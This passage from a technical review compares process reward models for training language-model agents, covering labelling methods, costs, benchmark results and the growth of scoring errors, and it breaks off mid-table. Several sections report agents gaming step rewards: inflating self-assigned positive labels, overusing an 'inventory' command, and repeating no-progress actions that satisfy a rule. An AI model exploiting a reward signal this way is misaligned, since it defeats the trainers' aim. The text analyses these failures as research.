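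Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and far more human feedback, and they released 800,000 step labels. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems, significantly more than an outcome-supervised one. Choosing which solutions to label, a technique called active learning, made the labels more effective.

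The two results don't necessarily conflict, since harder problems take more steps and give a final score more chances to miss an error. But the later experiment tested how well a scorer picks the best of many finished solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote those solutions. So the best-known evidence for PRMs doesn't show that they work as rewards.

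### Labels from repeated attempts

Human labels are expensive, especially for work that only experts can judge. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with computation. They took a partial solution, had a model finish it eight times, and checked the final answers. They considered two labels for the last step of the partial solution:

- The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer.
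- The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches it, and 0 otherwise.

Labeling a step by whether continuations from it succeed changes the target from correctness to the chance of success. A wrong step can be labeled good if the model corrects it later. This is more likely with the hard label, which marks a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds. If each continuation has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the step is more likely than not to be labeled good even though the model usually fails from there.

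Peiyi Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. As the number of continuations grew, the hard labels became less accurate, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. The team still trained on hard labels because they were simpler to use, and found no substantial difference between scorers trained on the two kinds of label.

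Unlike OpenAI, they also used the PRM as a reward. A 7-billion-parameter model improved as follows:

| Training | Grade-school problems | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Reward from an outcome model at the end | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Reward from Math-Shepherd at each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The step rewards improved on a learned outcome reward by about two points. The comparison didn't include a program that checks the answer, which later work on outcome rewards relied on. The results were also an early sign that a PRM can become less useful as the model it trains improves. Before reinforcement learning, using Math-Shepherd to pick the best of 256 answers scored 37.3% on a MATH subset, compared with 35.1% for taking the most common answer. After reinforcement learning, Math-Shepherd scored 41.1% and the most common answer scored 42.3%. The team thinks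 the original PRM was no longer good enough for the improved model.

### Rewarding the change

Amrith Setlur and colleagues argued for the third target in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). They proposed that a step's reward should be the change in the likelihood of a correct answer, and that a different model, which they call the prover, should supply that likelihood.

A separate prover is most clearly useful on a hard task. If the agent never succeeds, its chance of success is 0 before and after even an excellent step, so the step gets no reward. A somewhat more capable prover might succeed 10% of the time before the step and 30% after it, so the step gets a reward of 0.2. A prover that is too capable is also useless, because it would almost always succeed, whatever the agent had just done.

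Scoring each step by how much it changes the agent's own chance of success makes training updates less noisy, but it doesn't change their average direction. Averaged over many attempts, ordinary outcome training already reinforces each step in proportion to that change. Using a prover's chance of success instead can change the direction, although it may also favor steps that only the prover can exploit.

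*Rewarding Progress* reports that searching with PRMs trained to predict this kind of progress was more than 8% more accurate than searching with outcome models, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. The paper studied reasoning, where a model can continue a half-finished solution from the text alone.

### What the labels cost

For agents, labels from repeated attempts quickly become expensive. Suppose an attempt has T steps and the trainer starts K fresh rollouts after each one. A rollout that starts after step t has about T − t steps left to run, so the extra steps number

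K × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1 + 0] = K × T(T − 1)/2

or roughly KT²/2. With K = 8, the cost of labeling a single attempt is:

| Steps in the attempt | Extra steps | Multiple of the original attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360 | 36 |
| 50 | 9,800 | 196 |
| 100 | 39,600 | 396 |
| 500 | 998,000 | 1,996 |

Doubling the length of a task quadruples the number of steps that must be run. The trainer must also be able to return to every intermediate state. If the software can't save and restore the environment, each rollout has to replay the earlier steps, which raises the total to KT² steps, or 20,000 for a 50-step attempt. On a live website, replaying the steps may not lead back to the same state.

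Eight rollouts are too few to measure small changes in the chance of success. When the true chance is 50%, an estimate from eight rollouts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 25 points. To distinguish a real 10-point gain from noise at two standard errors, the trainer would need about 200 rollouts from each state. Labeling one 50-step attempt would then take 245,000 extra steps. A trained PRM reduces the noise by averaging over many similar steps, but only if it can identify which steps are similar.

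Tree search can reuse continuations across many labels, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes it as the most effective method for multi-step mathematics. Most PRMs built for agents avoid the extra rollouts altogether.

### Pooling attempts that pass through the same step

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, introduced a method called AgentPRM that uses only complete attempts from the start of each task. The agent tries the same task many times, and the trainer records every combination of state and action. The label for a combination is the average discounted result of all the attempts that passed through it:

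Q̂(s, a) = sum of those attempts' discounted results / number of those attempts

If ten attempts open the same drawer after the same history and four go on to succeed, the label is 0.4 before discounting.

This needs no fresh rollouts from the middle of a task, but its labels are less accurate where attempts diverge. Choudhury defines a state as including everything the agent has seen and done, so exact repeats soon become rare. When only one attempt takes an action from a given state, the label is that attempt's result, so every unique step in a failed attempt gets 0, however good it was. The labels don't directly separate good steps from bad ones in these cases, though the PRM can recover some of the difference by comparing similar steps across attempts.

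In each round of training, the current agent generates attempts. The trainer fits a new PRM to the labels, then trains the agent to produce responses that the PRM scores highly. A penalty keeps the agent close to the previous round's agent, because the PRM was trained only on that agent's behavior.

Choudhury tested a 3-billion-parameter model on household chores from ALFWorld. Its success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1% over three rounds. Sampling 16 responses at each turn and taking the one the PRM scored highest raised the final figure to 91.0%. GPT-4o, a much larger model given only instructions, scored 65.7%. This comparison shows that training on the task helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of step scores because Choudhury did not train a matching agent on outcome rewards alone. The paper gives the number of attempts per round as 10,000 in one place and 70,000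 in another, so it is hard to judge how much computation the method needs.

Some of his other experiments help explain what limited the agent. When he kept the first round's PRM but started half of the training examples from states that an expert agent had visited, the peak success rate rose from 73.9% to 82%. Prompting the agent to try varied strategies raised it to 84%. So the agent could have learned more from the first round's PRM if it had tried more good actions for the PRM to reward.

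With only 10,000 attempts, training was unstable, and success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then replaced half of the PRM's target with the change in a reference agent's expected result, estimated from 70,000 of that agent's attempts. Training became stable and success reached 82%, although the reference agent succeeded only 65% of the time. The reference agent is used much like the prover in *Rewarding Progress*.

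A variant called InversePRM needs no outcome reward. It trains the scorer to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's own and updates the agent to earn higher scores. With 10,000 demonstrations, the agent solved 82.8% of the tasks after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 63.4% for an agent trained to imitate the same demonstrations directly. The method requires an expert, which here was an agent that already solved 91.0% of the tasks.

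### Promise and progress

Nine months later, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University and Ant Group also used the name *AgentPRM*, but for a different method. They don't train the model to judge whether each step is correct, because an agent's action often has no clear right or wrong. For example, an agent that clicks the wrong button can press "back", and an agent trying to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which seems to take it further from its goal.

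Their PRM predicts the chance of success, which they call promise, but its training also penalizes errors in the change from one step to the next, which they call progress:

loss = (error in the predicted chance)² / 2 + β × (error in the predicted change)²

with β set to 1. The second term catches mistakes that the first barely notices. If the true chance rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the model predicts a fall from 0.6 to 0.5, each prediction is off by only 0.1, but the model has mistaken a helpful action for a harmful one.

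The labels come from temporal differences, that is, from changes in the PRM's own predictions during an attempt. Leaving out any discount for time, the label for a step is the prediction before it, plus the change across that step, plus 0.95 times the next change, plus 0.95² times the one after, and so on up to the final result. Suppose the PRM predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 after the first three steps of a four-step attempt. If the attempt then succeeds, the second step's label is

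0.4 + 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 0.3 = 0.96

If the attempt fails, the last change is −0.7 instead of +0.3, and the label is 0.06. The label in a short attempt therefore depends mostly on the outcome. A change 20 steps later would count for only 36% of its size, so labels in long attempts depend more on the PRM's existing predictions. The method avoids extra rollouts, but it trains the PRM partly on its own errors.

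Xi and colleagues compared this with labels from 16 fresh rollouts per step. The fresh rollouts used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens, and the scorers trained on their labels were slightly worse on two agent tasks and clearly worse on mathematics. The difference in tokens was modest because the agent tasks allowed at most 6 or 20 turns. Their method used 16 ordinary attempts per task, so by the arithmetic above, the token ratio should grow to about T/2, or 25 at 50 steps.

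Their main test used the PRM to guide a search in which the agent tries several actions at each turn and keeps the most promising branches. In the widest search, a 3-billion-parameter agent achieved these scores:

| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI, a grid world | TextCraft, a crafting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Step scorer that copies the final result to every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
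| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Removing the progress term lowered performance, though each test had only 90 to 100 tasks. This kind of search also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state to try another action. Choudhury rejects such search for agents because they often can't predict or undo the effects of an action. Xi and colleagues also used their PRM as a reward in two of the environments, where agents improved faster and more steadily than with the other scorers. That result is more relevant to training, but it is a much smaller part of their evidence.

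The progress term also assumes that an action always has the same effect in a given state. When the effect can vary, the change in the predicted chance reflects luck as well as the action's quality. For example, a vague web search that happened to return the right page would look like a good decision.

Web-Shepherd, another PRM from 2025, scores agents that use websites against a checklist, which makes its judgments easier to inspect. It first turns the user's request into checklist items, such as finding the product, choosing the right size and adding it to the cart. After each action, it rates the agent's progress on each item and combines the ratings into a score. The items are similar to MiRA's subgoals, but in Web-Shepherd the model that writes the checklist is also trained to score steps. If the checklist contains an unnecessary item, an agent that sensibly skips it will get a low score.

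### Step scores without step labels

Another group of methods trains a model only on final results and obtains step scores as a by-product. They rely on the fact that a language model's log-probability for a whole text is the sum of its log-probabilities for the parts. The trainer teaches a second copy of the model to make successful attempts more probable and failed ones less probable. The reward for a part of the text is then

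r = β × ln(probability under the trained copy / probability under the reference model)

If the trained copy gives an action a 40% probability and the reference model gives it 20%, the reward is β × ln 2, which is positive. The reward is negative if the copy gives the action a lower probability than the reference model does.

PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) applies this formula to every token and updates the scorer as the agent learns. *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) argues that token rewards are too noisy for long attempts. Its method, OPRL, gives one reward to each turn. OPRL trains the scorer on pairs of attempts, one better than the other, and adds each turn's standardized reward to the advantage of the whole attempt. The reference model is the previous version of the agent. Since the pairs come from attempts that the agent makes anyway,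 the method needs no step labels or extra rollouts.

This approach gives up direct evidence about individual steps. The training data show that one attempt was better than another, but not why. The scorer can only infer the reason from many pairs, for example by learning that checking for duplicates is common in successes and rare in failures. A group of attempts that all failed provides no such pairs, but the scorer can still rank the steps in it using what it has learned from tasks the agent sometimes solves. GiGPO and Self-Credit can't do this. The ranking is useful only if what the scorer learned also applies to the harder task.

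With a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs, success rates were as follows:

| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| Outcome reward, RLOO (a similar algorithm) | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| OPRL | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The lead over GiGPO on WebShop is within the variation between runs, but the lead on the puzzle is clearer. In a single-run test on WebShop, OPRL scored 89.1% when it rewarded each turn and 82.0% when it rewarded each token.

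OPRL also works when a judge model, rather than a program, decides which attempt is better. The paper reports gains of "up to 14%" and "48%" in simulated social conversations, but its results show increases of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale. The larger increase, from 6.68 to 7.16, is about 7%.

The paper also proves that its step rewards are a form of potential-based shaping and so don't change which policy is best. The proof assumes a perfectly trained scorer and applies to the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt. In training, the team credited each turn only with its own reward, so the proof doesn't cover the method they used.

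### Training the agent and its judge together

A PRM trained on one version of an agent may misjudge the next. In April 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, proposed making the agent its own judge, so that both change together. Before each action, their Self-Guide method has the agent assess its latest step in a sentence and label it positive, neutral or negative. The agent reads this assessment when it chooses its next action. The trainer converts the labels to +0.1, 0 and −0.1, adds them up, and combines the total with the outcome reward:

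R = outcome reward + λ × sum of the step labels

Self-Guide requires no extra rollouts, only some extra text at each turn. It can rank attempts in a group where every attempt failed, but because it adds up the labels, every step in an attempt still gets the same credit.

The method also removes any independent check on the labels, since the agent labels its own steps. GRPO reinforces everything the agent wrote in a high-scoring attempt, including the positive labels that raised the score. If success is worth 1 and each positive label 0.1, an agent that fails after labeling 50 steps positive earns 5, more than the 2 earned by an agent that succeeds in ten positive steps.

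The team therefore limits when the labels count. Over 100 training steps, λ stays at 0 until step 40, rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and then falls back to 0 by step 80. The agent thus learns to assess itself before the assessments affect its reward, and finishes training on the outcome alone. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, the timing mattered a great deal:

| Use of the self-assessments | Success rate |
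|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 32.0% |
| Reward at full strength from the start | 39.7% |
| Guidance only, with no reward | 49.2% |
| Reward from step 40, never withdrawn | 53.2% |
| Full schedule | 56.3% |

Most of the improvement came from letting the agent read its own assessments while working. The reward raised performance by seven points when it came late but lowered it by nearly ten when it came too early.

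Results with a 7-billion-parameter model again show how much success rates depend on the rest of the training setup. Self-Guide raised the model's WebShop success rate from 65.6% to 80.5%. In the OPRL experiments, the same base model reached 80.1% with plain GRPO and no step rewards.

Wang and colleagues also tried to avoid the slow start by training the small model to copy the assessments of a 32-billion-parameter model. The small model got better at judging recorded attempts, but training became unstable when its labels were used as rewards. The team attributes this to the small model having learned from a fixed set of attempts, which left it poorly calibrated for the new ones the agent produced as it improved.

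## Asking a general-purpose model to score each step

Most process reward models need training, and may need more for a new kind of task. Large language models are trained on a lot of text about shopping, cooking, accounting and code, so they can often judge whether a step was sensible without training on the task itself. Some researchers therefore skip that training and prompt one of these models to score each step.

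A trainer who uses a general-purpose model to score steps doesn't need to collect labels, but must decide what to ask the model. The trainer can request scores for a whole attempt, a score for each action, or a set of rules that ordinary code then applies. The trainer must also combine the model's answers with the final result, and doing this badly can make the agent worse.

### Marking an attempt against a rubric

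A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge uses to score an attempt. For the warehouse repair, it might include "finds the duplicate transactions" and "reports totals that match the database". A judge model can apply a rubric even when nobody has written a program to check the work.

In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (2026), Dumitru, Rane and colleagues at the data company Scale tested this on tasks that require many tools, such as databases, calendars and email. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,000 tasks, each with its own rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the agent's tool calls and their outputs and marked each criterion as passed or failed. The reward was the fraction of essential criteria passed, so an attempt that passed three out of five earned 0.6.

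| Result on the MCP Atlas benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric criteria covered | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Pass rate, with a threshold of 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Pass rate, with a threshold of 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

The agent also got better at stopping. Before training, it often ran until it hit the turn limit, but afterwards it usually declared the task finished.

These results compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they don't separate the effect of the rubric from that of 3,000 new training tasks. The team also credits practical changes such as truncating long tool outputs. Scale has an interest in the result because it offers the dataset to other developers.

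Dumitru and colleagues overstate the weakness of a pure outcome reward when they argue that it would give no signal on the more than 85% of attempts that don't fully solve the task. A failed attempt gives no signal only if every attempt in its group fails. At a uniform success rate of 15%, that would happen in about 27% of groups of eight, though a mix of easy and hopeless tasks would raise that share.

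The rubric can rank attempts that all failed, but it gives each attempt a single score. In one example, the agent had to compare billing complaints across two months, find out when the author of a ticket's first comment last logged in, and calculate average customer feedback. It found the login date, but then mistook the feedback question for a financial one and twice downloaded a company's share prices. If the attempt earned partial credit for the login date, GRPO would credit the share-price downloads as much as the steps that found the date.

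### Having a model write the rules once

To score individual steps cheaply, a trainer can ask a model for rules instead of marks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write 15 yes-or-no rules for each benchmark before training began. There are five rules in each of three categories:

- Evidence rules reward a step that reveals something relevant, such as the location of a mug the agent needs.
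- Execution rules reward a step that completes a required operation, such as picking up the mug.
- Invalidity rules penalize a step that the environment rejects or that repeats an action to no effect.

A parser fills in the details of each task, such as which object the agent needs and where it must go. Ordinary code then checks every step against the rules, so training requires no further calls to a model.

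TRCA combines two rewards. The foundational reward F pays whenever a step satisfies a rule, and also carries the penalties. The breakthrough reward B pays only the first time an attempt satisfies an evidence or execution rule. The step receives

r = (1 − λ)F + λB

with λ set to 0.8. If each rule is worth 0.2, three steps might score as follows:

| Step | F | B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the mug | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.20 |
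| Puts it down and picks it up again | +0.2 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Issues a command that the simulator rejects | −0.2 | 0 | −0.04 |

With the combination, an agent gets much less reward for repetition, though still a little. Dropping F would remove that incentive, but success on ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 88.3% when the team tried it. B also never deducts reward already given, so an agent that picks up the mug and then loses it keeps the reward.

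TRCA adds these rewards to the final result and, like GiGPO, compares steps taken from similar states. Averaged over three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 92.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.9% and 71.4% for GRPO. The strongest competing method, GraphGPO, connects the states visited in different attempts into a graph and rewards moves that lead towards success. It scored 91.7% and 75.5%, so TRCA's 0.3-point lead on ALFWorld is well within the variation between runs.

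To argue for scoring steps, Zhang and colleagues cite a sample of early attempts in which 85.6% of groups contained no success. They counted 72.2% of the actions from failed attempts as useful, but an action qualified if the environment merely accepted it, so the share that made progress was probably lower.

The rules work partly because these simulators report clearly what each action did. Each benchmark also needs its own code to turn that feedback into facts the rules can check. For the warehouse repair, someone would still have to write code similar to the milestone detectors BEACON needs, although a model would decide what to detect.

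### Letting the agent mark its own work

The agent is itself a general-purpose model, so it can also judge its own steps. In Self-Guide, the agent assesses each step as it goes. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes MISE, in which the agent reads the whole record after the attempt is over and marks each of its actions +1 or −1. Hindsight helps because some actions only make sense later. In a text-based cooking game, for example, taking a knife looks pointless until the recipe calls for chopped tomatoes.

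An agent that marks its own work can learn to be generous. MISE therefore adds a calibration reward, which compares the share of actions that the agent marked positive with the share of the available points that it earned. If the gap between the two is d, the calibration reward is

2 × (1.2 − 2d, limited to between 0 and 1) − 1

Suppose the agent earns 30% of the points. If it marks 40% of its actions positive, the gap is 0.1 and it receives the maximum of +1. If it marks 80% positive, the gap is 0.5 and it receives −0.6.

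Yao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the cooking game. They also checked the model's judgment against human labels for 764 actions.

| Training | Agreement with human labels | Task completion on new games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 17.2% |
| Rewards from the game only | 68.1% | 24.5% |
| Game rewards and random marks | 64.2% | 19.0% |
| Game rewards and the agent's own marks | 65.9% | 25.6% |
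| Game rewards, the agent's own marks and calibration | 72.3% | 28.9% |

The agent's own scores improved results by only about a point until the team calibrated them. Random scores gave considerably worse results than no scores, so extra feedback doesn't always help.

The uncalibrated marks were biased toward "inventory", a command that lists what the agent is carrying. The model approved 81% of its uses of the command. After training on those marks, the agent used it for 24.3% of its actions, up from 8.5%. With calibrated marks, the share rose only to 14.3%, so calibration reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

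Calibration can't remove this problem completely because it checks only the total share of actions marked useful. An agent that earns 30% of the points can mark the wrong 30% of its actions as useful and still receive the full calibration reward. The formula also assumes that the share of useful actions roughly matches the share of points earned. In a cooking task, an agent could take nine sensible actions and then ruin the dish, and an honest assessment would then lower its reward.

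### Keeping step scores from drowning the result

As with Self-Guide's labels, adding step scores to the outcome reward can let a long failure outscore a short success. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, studied this problem in agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their solution, ReNorm, gives each step

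r = p + R − 1

where p is the step's score from 0 to 1, and R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The agent also receives R at the end. Every step in a successful attempt therefore keeps its score, and every step in a failed attempt has 1 subtracted from it.

| Attempt | Step scores | Total without ReNorm | Total with ReNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four good searches, wrong answer | 0.9 each | 3.6 | −0.4 |
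| Two fair searches, right answer | 0.6 each | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Without ReNorm, training would favor the agent that got the answer wrong. ReNorm prevents any step in a failed attempt from earning a positive reward. The agent can still learn from failures because the training algorithm compares rewards with their expected values, so a reward of −0.1 can still reinforce a step when the expected value was −0.6.

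ReNorm did better than the alternatives in an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter agent. Averaged over three sets of questions, the agent answered 49.1% correctly with ReNorm and 38.4% with raw step scores. Adding all the step scores to the final reward gave 44.6%, and scaling them down so that their sum matched the range of the final reward gave 43.6%.

The formula has weaknesses that would matter more in longer tasks. A successful agent can raise its total by making extra searches, since each adds a positive score. Among failed attempts, one with ten steps scored 0.9 each gets a total of −1.0, while one with two steps scored 0.6 each gets −0.8, so the longer attempt ranks lower even though its steps were better. Xu and colleagues allowed only two or three turns per question, and the agent they examined settled on a single search, so their experiments couldn't reveal much of either effect.

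Their results also suggest that not every capable model will work as a judge. They tested models on about 2,000 search attempts with roughly equal numbers of good and bad steps. An untuned 8-billion-parameter model judged 59.0% correctly and a version fine-tuned for judging scored 61.3%, so neither was far above guessing. An untuned 235-billion-parameter model scored only 11.6%, because it often answered the user's question instead of grading the step. The same model had helped produce the benchmark's labels, which suggests that it could judge steps but didn't reliably follow this prompt.

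The differences were larger when the models' scores served as rewards:

| Source of the reward | Correct answers, 3-billion agent | Correct answers, 7-billion agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only, best method | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| Untuned 8-billion judge | 32.9% | 34.9% |
| Untuned 235-billion judge | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuned 8-billion judge | 37.5% | 40.0% |

For the larger agent, using untuned judges was worse than having no step scores. The judges returned a usable score only about 70% to 90% of the time during training, so part of the problem was that they sometimes failed to write their verdicts in a form the training program could read.

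### One yes-or-no question per step

DM-PRM avoids that problem by using a model that returns only probabilities. Fan and colleagues use Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" from TypeSafe AI that answers yes-or-no questions about a situation. They don't train it or give it any step labels. After each attempt, they send it the task and a log of what the agent did and what happened. For each step, they ask whether it made progress towards completing the task.

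Let pₖ be the probability that step k made progress. The step's credit is

cₖ = (pₖ − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities for all steps in all attempts at the same task. The floor of 0.1 keeps tiny differences from turning into large credits when every step scores about the same. The trainer then adds the credit to the advantage from the ordinary training method:

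Aₖ = ordinary advantage + w × cₖ

Both terms are now on a similar scale, and the weight w sets the balance between them. With w = 0, the agent trains on the ordinary advantage alone.

The table shows three steps from a failed warehouse attempt, in a group whose step scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The last two columns give each step's advantage with w = 1, first if all eight attempts failed, and then if one of the other attempts succeeded, in which case GRPO gives this whole attempt an advantage of −0.38.

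| Step | Probability of progress | Credit | Advantage, all attempts failed | Advantage, one other attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the duplicate records | 0.8 | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.02 |
| Rereads a file | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.78 |
| Opens the transactions file | 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.02 |

The agent can therefore learn to look for duplicates from a failed attempt. With ReNorm, it could do so only through the comparison with expected rewards. However, DM-PRM can also reinforce steps that don't help complete the task. Each step's credit depends only on its own score, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not potential-based shaping and can change what the agent finally learns.

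DM-PRM was added to GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO and tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter agent. The ALFWorld tests used rooms that appeared in training as well as new ones.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
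| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gains over GRPO were large, and on ALFWorld they appeared in all three runs. The agent also learned faster, reaching 80% in validation by iteration 70, while GiGPO took until iteration 120 and GRPO didn't reach it within 150. On WebShop, the gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO were smaller than the variation between runs. On ALFWorld chores that involve two objects in familiar rooms, GiGPO's success rate fell from 81.1% to 67.8% when the team added DM-PRM, although those results varied a lot between runs.

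The size of the gains again depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model with plain GRPO and reached 71.4% on WebShop, almost matching Fan and colleagues' result with DM-PRM. The two teams tested their agents differently, so DM-PRM's improvement within Fan and colleagues' own setup still stands, but the comparison suggests that 13 points is a generous estimate.

Fan and colleagues also found a flaw in the WebShop software that they and others use. It shuffles the list of shopping goals differently for training and testing, so 91% of the goals in a test environment can also appear in training. As far as they know, published results from this code have the same problem. When they kept the test goals out of training, DM-PRM's gain over GRPO shrank to about eight points (77.0% versus 69.2%, with one run each).

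Scoring took under 2% of the training time and cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run. The agent learned to finish its chores sooner, so a run with DM-PRM also took less time overall than one with GRPO. On benchmarks for locating where an attempt went wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 cost tens to hundreds of times as much as Jev.

Longer tasks would narrow that advantage. Each request can hold 24 questions, so a 50-step attempt needs three requests and a 500-step attempt needs 21. If every request includes the full log, Jev has to read about 70 times as much text for an attempt that is ten times as long.

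### Why the shopping agent learned to browse

In ALFWorld, comparing each step's score with those of all the other steps worked well. Opening and picking up objects scored above average, so the agent did more of both. The same comparison failed in WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so Jev correctly gave most purchases a low score, while searches scored well because they are hard to get badly wrong.

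The table shows the average scores in the first training iteration, where the mean over all steps was 0.20. The credits are based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.2.

| Action in WebShop | Average score | Credit for an average example |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0.46 | +1.3 |
| Opening a product | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Choosing an option, such as a size | 0.18 | −0.1 |
| Buying | 0.08 | −0.6 |

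These credits train the agent to search more and buy less, even though it can succeed only by buying something. In a short pilot run, attempts that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three iterations. Each score was reasonable for its own step, but comparing the scores penalized buying in general instead of only bad purchases.

Fan and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average for the same kind of action. A purchase that scores 0.28 when purchases average 0.08 now gets a credit of +1, and an average purchase gets 0. The credits for each kind of action add up to zero, so the agent learns which product to buy without becoming more or less likely to buy in general. The team also lowered the weight from 1 to 0.3, because the agent put off buying at full weight.

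A trainer can spot this problem before the first update by checking whether the actions needed to finish a task score below average. But with the fix, the agent learns when to buy only from the final outcome, so it can't learn this from a group where every attempt failed. The fix also requires a list of the kinds of action. WebShop has only a few pages and buttons, so its list is short. An agent that writes its own programs could load a table, check it and delete a file in a single step, and it is unclear what that step should be compared with.

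### Replacing the model with a simple rule

Fan and colleagues replaced Jev with a rule to test whether any step score would have worked. The rule gave a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or exactly repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. They trained each agent on ALFWorld for 60 iterations, with one run per setting.

| Training | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
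| GRPO | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| GRPO with the rule | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 72.1% | 82.9% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM, w = 0.3 | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM, reworded question | 72.9% | 77.1% |

The rule left the agent barely better than an untrained one, which scores 7.6% and 4.8%. The agent quickly stopped taking actions that had no effect, but it looked around, checked its inventory and examined objects more often. These actions produce a new message, so they satisfy the rule without advancing the task. Jev scored them close to zero, and with DM-PRM the agent almost stopped taking them.

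This is good evidence that DM-PRM's success depends on the content of its scores. It is weaker evidence that rules can't score steps well, because this rule used no information about the task. TRCA's rules take account of which object the agent needs, and a model of the same size trained with them reached 92.0% on ALFWorld.

### How much the scorer was told

DM-PRM also relies on some human-supplied task knowledge. The ALFWorld question includes examples of useful steps, such as opening a place the agent hasn't searched or picking up an object the task needs, and excludes returning somewhere without a reason. The WebShop question is longer, and the team chose it from four versions after testing them on scripted shopping trips. Writing a paragraph for each environment is much less work than labeling thousands of steps, but it still involves describing good behavior in that environment.

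Jev's input also includes the outcome of the attempt, because the last line of the log records success or failure. The outcome seems to have influenced scores modestly on ALFWorld. In the first 25 iterations of one run, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores and the outcome only 7%. The WebShop question also has an instruction to treat the purchased product as the right one if the attempt succeeded. In one pair of attempts at the same task, opening the product and buying it both scored above 0.9 in the successful attempt and below 0.1 in the failed one. Some of the WebShop credit therefore reflects the final result and goes to the steps that probably caused it.

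Jev is a closed model, and Fan and colleagues don't know what its developers trained it on. ALFWorld and WebShop are public, so its training data may include similar tasks. The tests also cover only one small agent, with attempts of at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. In these simulators, a careful reader can usually tell from the log whether a step helped. The warehouse repair would be harder to judge, because an early mistake such as a missed duplicate may not show in the log.

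## Whether step scores stay accurate as tasks get longer

DM-PRM's step scores helped agents whose attempts lasted at most 50 steps. It is less clear whether similar scores would help over hundreds or thousands of steps. They are needed more as attempts get longer, because groups in which every attempt fails become more common. But the scorer can also make more errors over a longer attempt, and those errors can add up.

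### How scoring errors accumulate

Suppose a scorer is typically off by 0.2 on each step (one standard deviation), and its errors at different steps are independent. Some scores are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Over T steps, the typical error in the total is

0.2 × √T

At 25 steps, this equals 1, the whole outcome reward for a success. At 400 steps, it is 4.

A constant bias adds up faster than random error because it doesn't cancel out across steps. A scorer that rates every step b too high overstates the total by b × T over T steps. If b is 0.02, a tenth of the random error per step, the total bias equals the total random error at 100 steps and is twice as large at 400.

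The total error stays bounded if the trainer rewards each step by the change in a potential, because errors in the intermediate potentials cancel. If the first and last potentials are each off by 0.2, their difference is typically off by 0.2 × √2, or 0.28, however long the task is.

| Steps | Random errors of 0.2 | Constant bias of 0.02 | Difference of potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
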